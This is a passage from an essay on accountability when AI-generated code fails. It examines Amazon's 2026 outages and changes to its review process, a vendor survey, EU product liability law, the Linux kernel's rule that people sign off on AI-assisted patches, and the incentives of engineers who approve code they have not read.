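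The second case is less clear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts, from press reports, four serious incidents that hit Amazon's retail website within a week in early March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the previous year, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

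Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its systems for letting the mistake spread further than it should have.

Press reports and Amazon also disagree about review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews. If that rule applied whether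 or not engineers used AI, it doesn't contradict Amazon's denial.

The reports therefore suggest that Amazon tightened human review for its most important retail systems, at least for a time. It is unclear whether Amazon still required a second reviewer after the 90 days. In July, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that AI tools were making the ability to review code more important. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November the company had revised its engineering guidelines to put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use.

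Neither Amazon failure is a confirmed example of unread AI-written code failing in production. Bun's 19 regressions are better evidence of such failures because Bun's creator traced them to the translation. In the accounts Amazon accepts, excessive permissions or bad advice caused the damage, and a reviewer reading a proposed code change might not have seen either.

Surveys seem to offer broader evidence, but they need careful interpretation. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a New Relic survey in which most teams said they often released AI-generated code without checking every line. A large majority of the organisations surveyed had suffered at least one production failure linked to such code within six months. New Relic also claims that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in production as human-written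 code reviewed by colleagues.

New Relic sells software for monitoring programs in production, so it benefits if companies believe this. The article gives neither the number of organisations surveyed nor a definition of a critical problem. We can't calculate a failure rate from the claim without knowing how much AI-written and human-written code the companies released. If machines write most of the code, as the article also says, most organisations would link some failure to AI even if its code were no worse than human-written code.

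### Who answers for the failure

Seemann imagines a programmer telling a judge that the language model wrote the bug. The judge replies, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you", and holds the programmer responsible for signing off on the release. Seemann doesn't claim this would be fair, but he expects courts to look for a responsible person however the team works, and companies to look for a scapegoat even when no law has been broken. When people typed the code, colleagues could at least point to whoever wrote the faulty line.

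Seemann's legal example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual engineers faced punishment. It is a weak precedent for honest mistakes because that software was built to cheat emissions tests. For an ordinary defect, the customer would more often make a claim against the company that sold the software. Seemann's warning is most persuasive for serious harm, where a prosecutor or regulator may ask who allowed the release and what that person knew.

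Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers who would be responsible if a subtle error in StrongDM's security software let an intruder in. Agents write and test that software, and nobody reads the code. The responsible party might be the three engineers who designed the process, the company that provided the model or the company that sold the product. The analysis argues that StrongDM's process makes tracing difficult by design, because no person reviewed the code or built the simulated services that agents tested it against. It predicts that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

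When AI-generated software fails, investigators can still examine the code and any saved logs. This will be slower than asking the person who wrote the code, and much slower if the team has lost the habit of reading code. Even if a perfect log led them to the faulty line, it would not settle who should pay for the damage.

The Stanford analysis is more convincing about what customers can learn. StrongDM could truthfully tell a buyer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it and that its satisfaction score passed a threshold, but the buyer would have no accepted standard for judging whether the score was high enough. Software contracts still use the disclaimers that companies wrote when people read the code. A confident seller could instead offer a warranty tied to test results, but the analysis notes that insurers have no category for pricing that risk.

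The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 will remove part of the uncertainty by treating software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

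A manufacturer can't escape liability under this rule by showing that an engineer did or didn't read the code. Its records still matter because a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence and, if it refuses, will presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive would do little for StrongDM's corporate customers, since only individuals can claim under it. It also wouldn't help the customer who paid $10 too much, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. These customers would have to rely on contracts and other laws.

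### The Linux kernel's rule

Every change to the kernel of Linux, the free operating system, carries a line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, add the line and take full responsibility. A second line records that a language model helped.

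It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every change. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, made no commitment to enforce it. Maintainers cannot directly tell whether a contributor read the code before signing.

The disclosure line used to have to name the model. Brauner (2026) removed that requirement in *coding-assistants* in July 2026, arguing that it gave companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. That may be right for judging a single change, but if developers later found that one model kept making a particular mistake, they could no longer use the line to find its other contributions.

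The rule calls for more than a signature when an AI assistant looks for bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant should try to build a *reproducer*, a small program that a maintainer can run to make the bug appear, and then check that its repair works. It must also state anything it could not test. The kernel's developers added these steps because unverified reports were wasting maintainers' time.

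### Signing without reading

Suppose an engineer must approve 40 changes a day. Reading each one properly takes 15 minutes, so reading them all would take ten hours. Over 250 working days, she approves 10,000 changes. If one change in 100,000 leads to serious consequences for her, her risk over the year is a little under 10%, so she may well decide to approve changes without reading them properly.

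Seemann expects people to "play the odds" in this way. He compares them with Danish drivers, who since June 2026 may use Tesla's driver-assistance system on condition that they keep paying attention and remain responsible for the car. Threatening to punish the engineer doesn't give her the time she lacks for review. If she would approve any change she received, requiring her signature only establishes whom to blame.

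But a person who expects to answer for a failure has a reason to try to prevent it, and she can do more than read the code. She can insist on a test at exactly $100, refuse a release that has access to card numbers, or keep a release at 1% for another day. The 1996 experiment in which accountability made people check automated advice more carefully gives this some support.

Other engineers also sign for things they haven't inspected. The person who releases a load of sterilised syringes hasn't opened them, but has checked the temperature record against validated limits. Aleti and colleagues similarly recommend that developers judge whether there is enough evidence to rely on an agent's code, instead of reading everything it produces. On this account, signing for unread code can add assurance if the signer examines that evidence and knows what would make it inadequate.

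The signature is then only as useful as the signer's willingness and power to refuse. The shop could check this by occasionally sending her a release with a failed test or excessive permissions and seeing whether she stops it. If she approves it, the shop should look at her workload before blaming her, since the company decides how many changes she has to sign. This is also a reason to make the company pay for failures, as the European directive does, since the company, unlike her, can hire a second engineer or release less code.
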